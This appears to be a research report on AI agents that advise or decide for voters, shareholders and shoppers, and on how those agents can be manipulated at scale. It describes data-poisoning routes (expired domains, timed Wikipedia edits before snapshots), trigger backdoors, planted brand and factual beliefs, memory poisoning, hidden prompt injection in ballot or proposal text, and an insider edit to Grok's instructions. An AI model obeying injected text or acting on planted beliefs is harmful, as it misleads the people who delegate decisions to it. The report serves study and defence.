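# AI agents that decide for many people, as targets of mass influence operations

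## What does it mean to let an AI agent judge for you?

A representative agent, in this report and not in the sense used in economic models, is an AI system that forms or carries out a political or purchasing judgment for a person. It might compare the candidates on someone's ballot and name the one closest to that person's views, or choose and buy a washing machine. Most such systems run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions. People use the model through an agent product, a branded assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, and several products may run on the same model. Strictly, an "agent" can also take actions itself, such as searching the web or filling in a form. The big assistants now do this, so the distinction between chatbot and agent matters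 less than how much of the decision the person hands over to the system.

Anyone who can change what an agent has learned or what it reads can change the judgments of the people who rely on it without contacting them. How much influence this gives depends partly on how much those people have delegated to the agent.

### Four degrees of delegation

An agent can inform, recommend, prepare a decision for approval, or act alone.

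Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, stayed at the first degree. *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that before the Maryland primary he photographed his ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for bullet points on each candidate. He checked some of the links before filling out the ballot. He made the choice himself, but Claude had selected which facts he saw about each candidate.

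Mia Taylor of Los Angeles County uploaded her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and Claude declined. She then said she wanted strategic options and links to well-regarded progressive groups. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. Claude answered once Taylor supplied a criterion, probably because a criterion turns a political question into a matching task, which these products do readily.

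Shopping is the plainest case of an agent preparing a decision for approval. The agent searches the shops, picks a product, adds it to the basket and stops at the payment page. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, did something similar when he voted. He uploaded his ballot, asked Claude to suggest the candidates who best matched his values, and finished in under half an hour. He approved every choice himself, but approval is a weak check if a person considers only the agent's reasons.

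At the fourth degree, nobody checks the agent's decisions. For example, members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) use digital tokens to vote on proposals, often about how to spend a shared treasury, and software on a blockchain records the result. A member could authorise an agent to read each proposal and vote with the member's tokens. American public elections don't allow this, because a person must still cast the ballot.

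Each step up removes a chance for the person to catch a mistake, but even the first degree can do harm. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Javaid (2026), in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much.

### From training to answer

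Suppose a voter uploads the text of a local housing measure and asks, "How should I vote on this measure?" The model produces its answer by drawing words, one after another, from a probability distribution:

$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{instructions},\ \text{memory},\ \text{question},\ \text{documents},\ \text{measure})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has fixed before the voter types anything. The context, to the right of the bar, is the text that the model reads for this question. An outsider can try to change the weights or the context.

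Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the developer adjusts $\theta$ so that the model better predicts vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. Most of what the model can tell the voter about rent control without looking anything up comes from this stage. The measure itself is probably too recent to appear in the text, but old arguments about similar measures do appear, as do the reputations of the groups behind them. Pretraining is also the first stage at which outsiders can influence the model, because anyone who publishes on the open web may be writing training data. Data poisoning means doing so deliberately to change what the trained model says or does. It is slow, because a developer has to collect the text and train a new model on it, but the change to $\theta$ then reaches every user of that model.

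Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers, follows instructions and refuses requests. It is probably why Claude turned down Taylor's first question, and why ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whose session Javaid describes, that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. Developers write or buy most of the material for this stage, so outsiders have less opportunity to influence it than the earlier stage. Outside material can still enter through purchased datasets, contractors and users' ratings of answers.

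The operator's instructions come next. The operator, the company that runs the product, puts standing instructions ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Outsiders normally can't write these instructions without breaking in, but the operator's own choice of words matters. The political scientist Andrew Hall tested this for *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. Hall wrote instructions that set out the voting principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, and ran 35 real shareholder proposals through a Claude model. The model agreed with ISS on over 90% of them. Small changes of wording, such as stressing "stakeholder accountability" over "long-term shareholder value", shifted the agreement rate noticeably. This was a small trial by one person, and Hall does not say how large the shifts were, but it suggests that an operator can change many answers without changing the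 model.

The product may then add information it has stored about the user, such as that she rents and distrusts developers. Without this kind of memory, the agent could not represent anyone in particular. An outsider can plant a lasting instruction or preference in that memory when the agent reads a web page or opens a prepared link and stores a line from it as though the user had asked it to. This is called memory poisoning. Each success affects only one person, but it also affects the agent's later answers for that person.

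For a local measure, retrieval probably matters most. In retrieval, the agent writes search queries while preparing an answer, picks outside documents from the results and copies passages into its context. Anyone with a website can compete to be included. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in formats that chatbots prefer, such as bullet points. Writing and placing web content so that AI products retrieve, cite or recommend it is known in the trade as generative engine optimisation, and much of it is ordinary publicity. A candidate can also lose ground by publishing little. When Johnson asked about immigration in his state's Senate race, ChatGPT gave a list of positions for the incumbent, Shelley Moore Capito, and much less for Rachel Fetty Anderson, because fewer details of her views were public.

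The text of the measure can also be used to influence the agent. The people who write it want it to pass, and the agent has to read it, whereas a hostile web page might never turn up in the search results. The writers can include text that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Hall reversed his own delegate's advice by hiding an injection in a shareholder proposal. Writers can also influence the agent without hiding anything, by choosing phrases that models tend to favour.

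The model receives everything in its context as one long sequence. Markers show which part came from the operator and which from a web page, and post-training teaches the model to give the operator's part more authority, but this learned behavior sometimes fails. The model writes its answer last, and no outside text enters at that stage unless the agent searches again, as it often does. If the product saves part of the conversation to memory, an error in this answer can become an input to the next one.

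### The case for a political delegate

Proposals for AI delegates are older than the products that might carry them out. In a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a software agent that learns from whatever data the citizen chooses to share and predicts how that citizen would vote on each bill. Citizens would pick the algorithm from an open marketplace, and could let the agent vote on its own, have it ask before every vote, or choose something in between. Liat Lavi's short paper *One Person, One Bot* (2025) also proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate, as a way back to direct democracy.

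*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest recent case for letting an AI agent judge for you. It is an excerpt from *Rewiring Democracy*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They argue that representatives exist because citizens can't all be in the room for every decision, but citizens can send them only coarse signals, because an election bundles many issues into one choice. Ballot measures are more specific but allow only yes or no, and a popular idea can fail over a detail of wording and then wait years for another try. An agent that knew a person's views could advise on far more questions than anyone has time to study. Far more speculatively, in their words, voters could authorise it to vote, and millions of such agents could debate and amend laws among themselves. They also argue that people with less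 money vote less often, and that giving everyone a delegate might narrow that gap.

The point about time is the strongest part of this, and it doesn't depend on speculation. California's ballot in November 2024 carried ten statewide propositions. Hall notes that the official voter guide ran to 128 pages, and that judges, school boards and water districts came further down the ballot. Most voters he knows study the top of the ticket, skim a few propositions, and then guess or leave blanks. Powers spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote, compared with one hour when he used Claude. In a poll of 1,036 adults for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 30% said it was difficult to find factual information about candidates and their positions. Hardly anyone researches a whole ballot thoroughly, so it is fairer to compare an AI delegate with a tired voter near the end of a long one.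 Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, makes much the same point to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) adds some experimental support. It describes a chatbot built to inform voters in the 2024 general election, which researchers tested on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used it rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. These results are self-reported, and a purpose-built guide is an easier test than a general assistant that draws on the open web. *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports a much worse result for general assistants. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found a material flaw in 90% of more than 12,500 responses that experts judged. A flaw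 could be a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so the headline overstates the result when it says the tools are "wrong" 90% of the time.

Schneier and Sanders warn that an agent might misread its owner, favor the company that built it, or be hacked, and that citizens who stop arguing about politics may lose the ability to form views at all. To guard against misreading, they sensibly propose that the agent guess its owner's position on a new question, check the guess, and learn from the result how often it needs to ask. This would catch an agent that misunderstood its owner's values, but it would do little about one that was misinformed about the measure being voted on. If a planted source has misled the agent into believing that a housing bill lowers rents, and the owner wants lower rents, the two will agree on the vote and the check will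 pass. Schneier and Sanders also suggest that people who trust their agent for background information might not need to do their own research, but those people would be the most vulnerable to this kind of error.

### What exists in late 2026

People already commonly get help with their ballots from general AI assistants that anyone can open on a phone. This help goes no further than the third degree.

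Shareholder voting has gone further. Funds hold shares for their clients and must vote on thousands of proposals a year, and for decades most have relied on two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, for votes attached to $7 trillion of client assets. According to Hall, the bank presents the system as independent because it follows the client's principles and has no agenda of its own. Someone still has to write those principles down, and Hall's trial with ISS's rules suggests that the votes depend heavily on the wording. JPMorgan had published little about the design when Hall wrote. The most important open question is whether Proxy IQ recommends votes, drafts them for a portfolio manager to sign, or casts them unattended, since "AI system to vote $7 trillion" could describe any of the three.

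The blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). Shopping agents can already search, compare and fill a basket, and whether a person confirms the payment depends on the agent and its settings.

### How many people do this?

Surveys on this subject are easy to misquote because a small change in the question changes the answer a lot. Javaid, for example, misquotes the best-known figure, reporting that about half of American adults use chatbots and that "about 42 percent of users" search for information with them. The question tables in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) show that 42% is the share of all US adults, and that the share among chatbot users is 86%. *Americans and AI 2026*, the accompanying report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), also gives the figure as about four in ten US adults. The question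 covered searching for any kind of information, including recipes, so neither number measures political use.

Pew asked directly about elections in an October survey, reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). For *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, the polling firm Change Research asked registered voters about their plans. Of the three surveys, only Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) separates learning about politics from choosing a candidate.

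| Survey (2026) | Base | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 5,119 US adults | Use chatbots "to search for information" | 42% |
| Pew, February | 5,119 US adults | Use chatbots "to get news" | 13% |
| Pew, October | 5,273 US adults | Use chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research, May | 1,892 respondents, weighted to registered voters | Plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
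| Verasight, March | 1,000 US adults | Never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 56% |
| Verasight, March | 1,000 US adults | Very or somewhat comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for | 37% |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Verasight's 56% leaves 44% who use a chatbot for something political, most often to fact-check something they saw or heard, while Pew's 8% covers one election in one autumn. Hall, with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, estimates that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT for political advice, which could mean anything from a summary to a recommendation on how to vote. A figure of two in five is also attributed to the National Conference on Citizenship, but it is best left aside until someone can trace it to a survey question and the group that was asked.

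None of these questions measures how many people voted as a chatbot suggested. Verasight's comes closest, but it measures comfort with the idea; 63% were not comfortable, including 38% who were "not at all" comfortable. In the AP-NORC poll, only 9% had high confidence in the accuracy of information from AI tools and search results. For now, far more people ask a chatbot than let it decide for them, but the number who let it decide is unknown.

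Many people also receive AI answers that they never asked for. Six in ten US adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. The research organisation ISD says that a small proportion of voters "knowingly" turn to chatbots for politics. A voter who searches for a ballot measure and reads the AI summary at the top has also let an agent inform them, perhaps without noticing.

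## Why would influencing a few agents move many decisions?

To change a million votes, a campaign normally has to reach at least a million people. If those people all take advice from the same agent product, the campaign can try to influence that product instead. How much this helps depends on how many products the decisions are spread across, and on whether what misleads one product also misleads the others. The small model below illustrates both factors with invented numbers.

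### A model of joint failure

Suppose people delegate $N$ decisions to AI products. Product $i$ handles a share $s_i$ of them, and the shares add up to 1. Each product fails with probability $p$, whether from an attack or an unintended error, and when it fails, all its decisions go wrong. The failures of any two products have correlation $r$. At $r = 0$ any two products fail independently, and at $r = 1$ they always fail together.

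Let $X_i$ equal 1 if product $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. The number of wrong decisions is then $W = N\sum_i s_i X_i$. Its average is $Np$ however the market divides, because the shares always add up to 1. The variance, which measures how far the result tends to stray from that average, does depend on the division. Each product contributes $s_i^2\,p(1-p)$, and each pair of different products contributes $2s_i s_j\,r\,p(1-p)$. Write $H$ for the sum of the squared shares, which economists use as a measure of market concentration. The products $s_i s_j$ over all ordered pairs of different products add up to $1-H$, so

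$$\mathrm{Var}(W) = N^2 p(1-p)\,[H + r(1-H)]$$

With $n$ equal products that fail independently, the variance would be $N^2p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of targets, meaning how many equal, independent products would carry the same risk of joint failure as the actual market:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{H + r(1-H)}$$

If three products make 50%, 30% and 20% of the decisions, $H = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$. The market then has 2.6 effective targets if failures are independent, but only 1.3 if $r = 0.6$. Adding more products doesn't help much when $r = 0.6$, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't rise above $1/r$, about 1.7, even with an unlimited number of tiny products.

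The table shows how this affects the size of the losses when $N$ is one million and $p$ is 5%. The average loss is 50,000 decisions in every row. The correlated row assumes that 60% of the time a common cause makes all three products fail or all three hold, and that the rest of the time they fail independently.

| Market | Effective number | Chance that some decisions go wrong | Chance that more than half go wrong |
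|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Three products (50/30/20), $r = 0.6$ | 1.3 | 9% | 3.2% |
| Three products (50/30/20), $r = 0$ | 2.6 | 14% | 0.5% |
| Twenty equal products, $r = 0$ | 20 | 64% | Below one in a billion |

When a few agents decide for many people, failures are rarer but larger. For shopping this may not matter much, since a million people who buy the wrong washing machine lose about the same amount whether they do so in one episode or twenty. It matters more in elections, where only the majority counts. One large error in a single direction can change the result, while scattered errors in both directions mostly cancel out. An election decided by two percentage points flips if slightly more than 1% of voters switch sides.

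### What an attack costs

The model treats failure as bad luck, but an attacker picks the target. Suppose an attack costs a fixed amount $F$, however many people use the product, and changes a fraction $a$ of the decisions that pass through it. The attacker then pays

$$\text{cost per changed decision} = \frac{F}{a\,s_i\,N}$$

Suppose there are ten million decisions, $F$ is \$200,000 and $a$ is 2%. An attack on a product with half the market then changes 100,000 decisions at a cost of \$2 each, while the same attack on a product with 1% of the market changes 2,000 decisions at \$100 each. Door-to-door canvassing has no such economy of scale, because the millionth conversation takes about as long as the first.

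If the attack also works on every other product, the same \$200,000 changes 200,000 decisions at \$1 each, however many products share the market. A weakness shared by all products is therefore worth as much to an attacker as a weakness in one product that has the whole market. Much of $F$ is probably the cost of testing, and anyone can question a public chatbot thousands of times before publishing anything. The fraction $a$ is the least certain number because it also depends on how often people follow the agent.

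### How concentrated is the market?

Nobody publishes how many political or purchasing judgments each product handles, so visits and users have to serve as proxies. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), using estimates from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, reports that ChatGPT had 56.6% of October's web visits to seven large chatbots, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%, while DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot shared the rest. Other measures give quite different results. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT's market share was 46.4% at the end of May. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions in September.

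The last two columns apply the formula to these shares.

| Source | What it counts (2026) | ChatGPT's share | Effective number, $r = 0$ | Effective number, $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Newsday | Assistant market worldwide, May | 46.4% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Momentic | Web visits worldwide, October | 56.6% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Momentic | Web visits in the United States, October | 62.9% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
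| Momentic | Web visits in the United Kingdom, September | 68.2% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| EconoTimes | Web and app sessions on six chatbots, September | Over 81% | 1.4–1.5 | 1.1–1.2 |

The market has become less concentrated. By Momentic's figures, ChatGPT had 76.5% of visits in February 2025, and the effective number at $r = 0$ was 1.7. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) concludes that marketers can no longer reach most of the audience by optimising for one platform. The same applies to anyone running an influence campaign.

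All of these figures miss a lot of use. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) shows that 17% of US adults ever use Copilot and 14% use Meta AI. Copilot has only about 1% of US web visits because most people use it inside Windows, Edge or Microsoft's office software, and Momentic leaves out Meta AI because it has no separate website. The figures also omit the AI summaries in Google's search results, which would add to Google's share. Counting products can also overstate variety, since some share a model. For example, Microsoft launched Copilot on an OpenAI model.

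The last column of the table varies much less than the one before it. If products fail together as often as $r = 0.6$ implies, it hardly matters whether ChatGPT has 46% of the market or 68%, so it is more important to know the size of the correlation than ChatGPT's exact share.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The theory comes from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who formalised "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. Suppose two employers can each rank applicants by their own judgment or with a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Each does better by adopting the algorithm, but if both adopt it, they can end up with worse hires, because one of two independent rankings would sometimes have picked out a good applicant whom the shared ranking misses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result as correlated failures that can lower overall welfare, even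 though the shared rule looks best to each user. Similarly, voters who choose an agent each sensibly pick the product that seems most accurate, without considering that everyone else is picking it too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance, and every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend holds, making models more accurate will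 not make their errors more independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation by giving four small open models true-or-false style questions built around common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Their formula for the effective number of forecasters is the one above with equal shares, and it implies that a thousand agents running on one model count as about 1.4 independent ones. They attribute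 part of the correlation to post-training. In one family of models, a step that trains the model towards answers people prefer raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version with 70 billion weights.

The big commercial products may be more alike than that. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This number probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models are also several generations old. Still, human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3,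 according to earlier work that Spiro cites.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the whole approach, although two of its authors had helped to build the case for monoculture. It points out that two students who have never met will both fail the hard questions in an exam. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But the correlation also disappeared when they applied the same method to OpenAI's models alone, which almost certainly do share mistakes. Without different models for comparison, the method had attributed every shared mistake to a hard question. The correlation came back as they added models from other developers. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell whether the models are really independent or so alike that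 the test fails.

This dispute matters less than it seems when estimating how many people get a wrong answer on the same day. If every product gets a question wrong because the question is hard, all their users are still misled together, so raw correlation is the right input for the model. Putting Begin and colleagues' 0.40 and Spiro's 0.77 into the formula with October's worldwide shares gives 1.6 and 1.2 effective targets. I read these only as a rough range, since neither study measured political or shopping advice.

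A more serious gap is that all of this work measures accidental mistakes, while an attacker needs to know how often products fail together under attack. That probably depends on the route of attack. Changing one operator's instructions affects only that operator's users, so the correlation between companies is close to zero. A false web page that several products retrieve could mislead all of them at once, and text planted on the open web could enter several developers' training data. A single value of $r$ is unlikely to cover all of these routes.

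### Blocs in blockchain organisations

Blockchain organisations make this kind of concentration unusually easy to study, because anyone can see who holds and delegates voting tokens. Counting voters in these organisations can mislead, because some voters have such similar interests in the outcomes that they act as one. James Austgen and colleagues proposed a measure called voting-bloc entropy, which *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) describes as a way to quantify how voting blocs affect decentralisation. The measure groups such voters together, adds up each group's voting power, and calculates how evenly power is spread across the groups. In a simple version that considers only the largest bloc, with share $b_{\max}$, the entropy is $-\log_2 b_{\max}$.

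Suppose 100 members hold 1% of the tokens each. If they all vote independently, the entropy is 6.6 bits. If 50 of them form a bloc, it falls to 1 bit, although the number of voters and everyone's holdings are unchanged. Members who hand their votes to one agent product would also form a bloc in effect whenever a fault in the product moved all their votes in the same direction, even if they had never met and wanted different things.

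Voting power in DAOs is very concentrated even without AI. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 DAOs and found that in 39 of them the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. This is partly because some members give up their votes for convenience. In Curve, one such organisation, members get full voting power and the largest payouts only if they lock up their tokens for four years. Many don't want to, so they hand the tokens to an intermediary that locks them up, pays out most of the profit and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now has 53% of Curve's voting power, and other intermediaries have 57% and 65% of the votes in two similar organisations.

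Delegation can also concentrate power. Austgen and colleagues argue that in theory it should spread power, by transferring the votes of large but inactive holders to other people. Pahari and colleagues found that it more often concentrated power or made little difference. Messias and Ide found that a single delegate had more than half of all delegated power in ENS, which manages internet-style names for blockchain addresses, although tens of thousands of accounts had delegated. They partly blame the website where members choose a delegate, which sorts candidates by their existing voting power. Default settings and lists of the most-used apps would similarly favor an agent product that is already popular.

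### The precedent of proxy advisers

Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, already influence many shareholder votes through their recommendations. Hall's *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* puts their combined market share at over 90% and cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing votes by 20 percentage points.

This influence is hard to measure because ISS and the shareholders may simply agree. If a company pays its chief executive lavishly while its share price collapses, many investors would vote against the pay plan without any advice. A 2016 study by Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen addressed this problem by comparing nearly identical companies on either side of a cutoff. ISS looked more closely at companies whose returns fell below the cutoff, so those just below it were more likely to get a negative recommendation than those just above it. The study estimated that a negative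 recommendation on executive pay in 2010 and 2011 cut support by about 25 percentage points. An earlier study of uncontested director elections, by Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan, estimated an effect of only 6 to 10 points after allowing for what investors already knew about the companies. The influence is real on either estimate, but its size seems to depend on the kind of vote.

Hall imagines that five years from now, three AI systems control 80% of proxy votes: JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, a system from the asset manager BlackRock, and one from a startup. They have different instructions and training data. An activist who wants a proposal to pass works out which framing wins each model's approval and writes the proposal accordingly, instead of lobbying shareholders.

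On the numbers alone, this would be an improvement. If the three systems split the 80% evenly and the rest is widely scattered, the market has 4.7 effective targets at $r = 0$, compared with about 2.5 for two advisers who split 90%. At $r = 0.6$ the figure drops to 1.5, so the gain depends on the systems being different. Hall's worry makes more sense as a point about how easy an attack is. Activists already write proposals with ISS in mind, but they can't show an ISS analyst 500 drafts in private and keep the one that works. They could do that with a model if they had access to it or to a similar one. Hall also suspects that AI systems can be swayed by some kinds of framing that would not sway people, and his own hidden text is an example.

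### Operators, insiders and governments

An agent's operator already has the access that an outsider would need to gain. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had bypassed the company's review process. The change required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

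One edit to the bot's instructions applied to everyone who asked it a question on X, and nobody had to retrain the model, publish a web page or persuade any users. For whoever had access, $F$ in the cost formula was close to zero. xAI did not name the person who made the edit. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

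An authorised change works in the same way. A company could make its assistant slightly more favourable to a policy the company supports, and its own reviewers would approve the edit. Governments can also require such changes. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Every domestic product has to comply, so users can't avoid the rules by switching from one to another. In the model, $r$ is close to 1 in this case, however many companies compete.

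Influence can also run from companies to governments. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues warn of "normative centralization", in which a government that builds its services on a commercial model also adopts the values the developer wrote into it, and some authority passes from elected officials to the company. They note that this can happen even when the model works exactly as its developer intended.

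### Weren't search engines and broadcasters already bottlenecks?

Google already provided much of the leverage that comes from influencing a few AI agents, because it has handled roughly nine in ten web searches for years. Publishers have long written pages to suit its ranking, and Hall expects people who draft ballot measures to likewise write them to suit AI models.

I think agents still differ from both search engines and broadcasters. A search engine returns a list, and the person choosing from it can notice that the results disagree. An agent reads the results and either passes on one conclusion or acts on it. A broadcaster also delivers a single message, but does so in public, where opponents and regulators can hear it and object. An agent answers each person privately and in different words, so a slight bias is much harder to detect from outside.

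Many agents still find their documents through a search engine, so a page that ranks highly in one index could reach the users of several products. This is a reason to expect a higher $r$ between agents that otherwise have little in common.

### Aren't a few products easier to repair?

This reply is stronger, because the same central control that let one edit spoil Grok's answers also let xAI restore them for every user at once. A large company can pay for a security team and staff to watch for attacks, while some of the twenty small products in the table might stay broken for months. The model leaves out this advantage because it gives every product the same $p$.

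Suppose better defenses cut a single dominant product's chance of failure from 5% to 2%. The average loss then falls from 50,000 decisions to 20,000. The chance that more than half the decisions go wrong is 2%, compared with 0.5% for three independent products and 3.2% for three correlated ones. So if rival products mostly share the same weaknesses, a well-run monopoly could be safer than a competitive market, even against the large joint failures that make concentration dangerous. It is unclear whether real companies have such an advantage, and a monopoly would not protect people from its own operator.

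Repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault. People spotted the Grok edit within hours because the bot was bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations. If an edit had only made its answers slightly favor one side of a ballot measure, each user would have seen a single reasonable-looking answer, with nothing to compare it to. Voters who found out after the count couldn't change their ballots, whereas a shopper can often return a washing machine.

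## Can outsiders change what a model learns in training?

An outsider who plants text in a model's pretraining data can aim for a backdoor or a belief shift. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the model might answer normally until its context contains a particular nonsense word, and then produce gibberish. A belief shift, which matters more for mass influence, is a general lean towards a claim, person or brand, and it needs no trigger. Researchers have planted both in small models, and the backdoors took very little text.

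A belief shift planted by poisoning the training data affects everyone who asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor affects only conversations that contain its trigger, which ordinary voters and shoppers never type. A backdoor could still be useful against an agent that reads outside documents, because the writer of a shareholder proposal, for example, could include the trigger in the proposal. But that writer would have to poison the training data long in advance, and could instead try a prompt injection without that preparation. Ordinary testing tends to miss both backdoors and belief shifts, because testers don't know a backdoor's trigger, and to recognise a belief shift they need to know how the model would have answered without the poison.

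### Getting text into the training data

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set, and studied the damage that would follow. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could get any data into a training set at all.

Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the contents later. If a listed domain expires, whoever buys it can change what developers download from it after that. In 2023, \$60 would have bought control over 0.01% of the images in either of two large image datasets, LAION-400M or COYO-700M. With \$1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined.

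Wikipedia matters more for language models. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker could predict to the minute when the software would copy a given article, then edit it just beforehand. Moderators would soon repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the false version. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted their recommended check that downloaded files haven't changed.

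### Does planted text survive post-training?

People normally use a model only after post-training, which might erase whatever an attacker planted earlier. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then gave the models standard post-training for helpfulness and safety.

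Three of their attacks were backdoors, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat private text from its context, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was a belief shift, for which they wrote imitation conversations. In some, a user asks which of two brands is better, such as whether HP or Epson makes more reliable printers, and the assistant always prefers the same one. In others, the assistant answers factual questions incorrectly. They used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual questions, and kept some wordings of each question out of training to use in testing.

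The belief shift was still measurable after post-training, and every backdoor survived except the one for harmful requests. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model with the planted belief answered that Texas is slightly smaller and supported this with false areas in square miles.

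This shows that a planted belief can last, but 0.1% is a lot of text. An attacker would have to supply a billion of every trillion tokens in the dataset. The test was also fairly lenient. It counted a success whenever the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, which doesn't show how often users would have seen that answer.

### What 250 documents did

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a far smaller amount was enough. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a short passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. After training, the researchers compared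 what each model wrote with and without the trigger in its prompt.

The trigger reliably produced gibberish at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no protection. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If attackers instead need a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset helps them because it gives them more places to plant those documents. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

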